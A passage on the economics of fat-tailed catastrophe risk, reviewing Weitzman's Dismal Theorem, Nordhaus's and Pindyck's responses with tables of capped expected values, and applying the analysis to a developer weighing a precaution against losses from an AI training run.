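Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In his 2010 paper he objects to letting the value of consumption grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under Weitzman's original assumption, people should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus also argues that evidence can limit the uncertain parameter. He uses ice-core records to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would remove the infinity.

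He also tested whether the tail of real disasters is fat enough to produce an infinite result, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The probability of a fall beyond a given size declined as a power of that size, with an exponent of 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the worst. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, an infinite result would require an η of at least 4, higher than people normally show. However, his formula needs the exponent of the density, which is one lower than the exponent he appears to have estimated. Correcting this lowers the minimum η to 3, or to 2.4 for the worst disasters. The record is also a doubtful guide to global catastrophes, because a country in collapse can usually still trade with other countries or get help from them.

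Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. He compares two distributions of warming that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. One has a thin tail, which falls exponentially, and the other a fat tail, which falls as a power law. He assumes that consumption is 1/(1 + warming in °C) and takes η = 2. Without a cap, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. The table shows the results when the value stops rising at a given level of warming.

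| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| No cap | 13 | Infinite |

With a low cap, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, as Pindyck says can happen. The thin tail gives a higher chance of moderate warming, and the cap removes most of the effect of the extremes.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already accepted that capping the losses or cutting off the tail removes the infinity, but argued that the result then depends on how this is done, as the fat-tail column shows. More data help if the cap stays fixed, because the chance of reaching it shrinks. But for any given amount of data, a high enough cap still determines the result.

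The training-run decision has the same difficulty if the loss isn't fixed. Suppose the loss from reaching T is at least 1 billion dollars, and the chance that it exceeds x billion is 1/x. Without a cap on the loss, the expected loss is infinite. If the loss is capped at M billion dollars, the expected loss is (1 + ln M) billion dollars. A precaution that prevents the whole loss and costs 500 million dollars is then worth taking if the largest possible loss is above the figure in the table.

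| Upper limit on T (FLOP) | Chance that the run reaches T | Largest possible loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 11% | $33 billion |
| 10^41 | 7% | $400 billion |
| 10^56 | 3% | $730 trillion |

With a limit on T of 10^36 or 10^41, a developer who thinks the capability could cause a trillion dollars of damage should pay. With a limit of 10^56, she should pay only if the damage could exceed six years of the world's output. She has to choose a cap on the loss and a limit on T, but she can publish a table like this to show others which combinations would change her decision.
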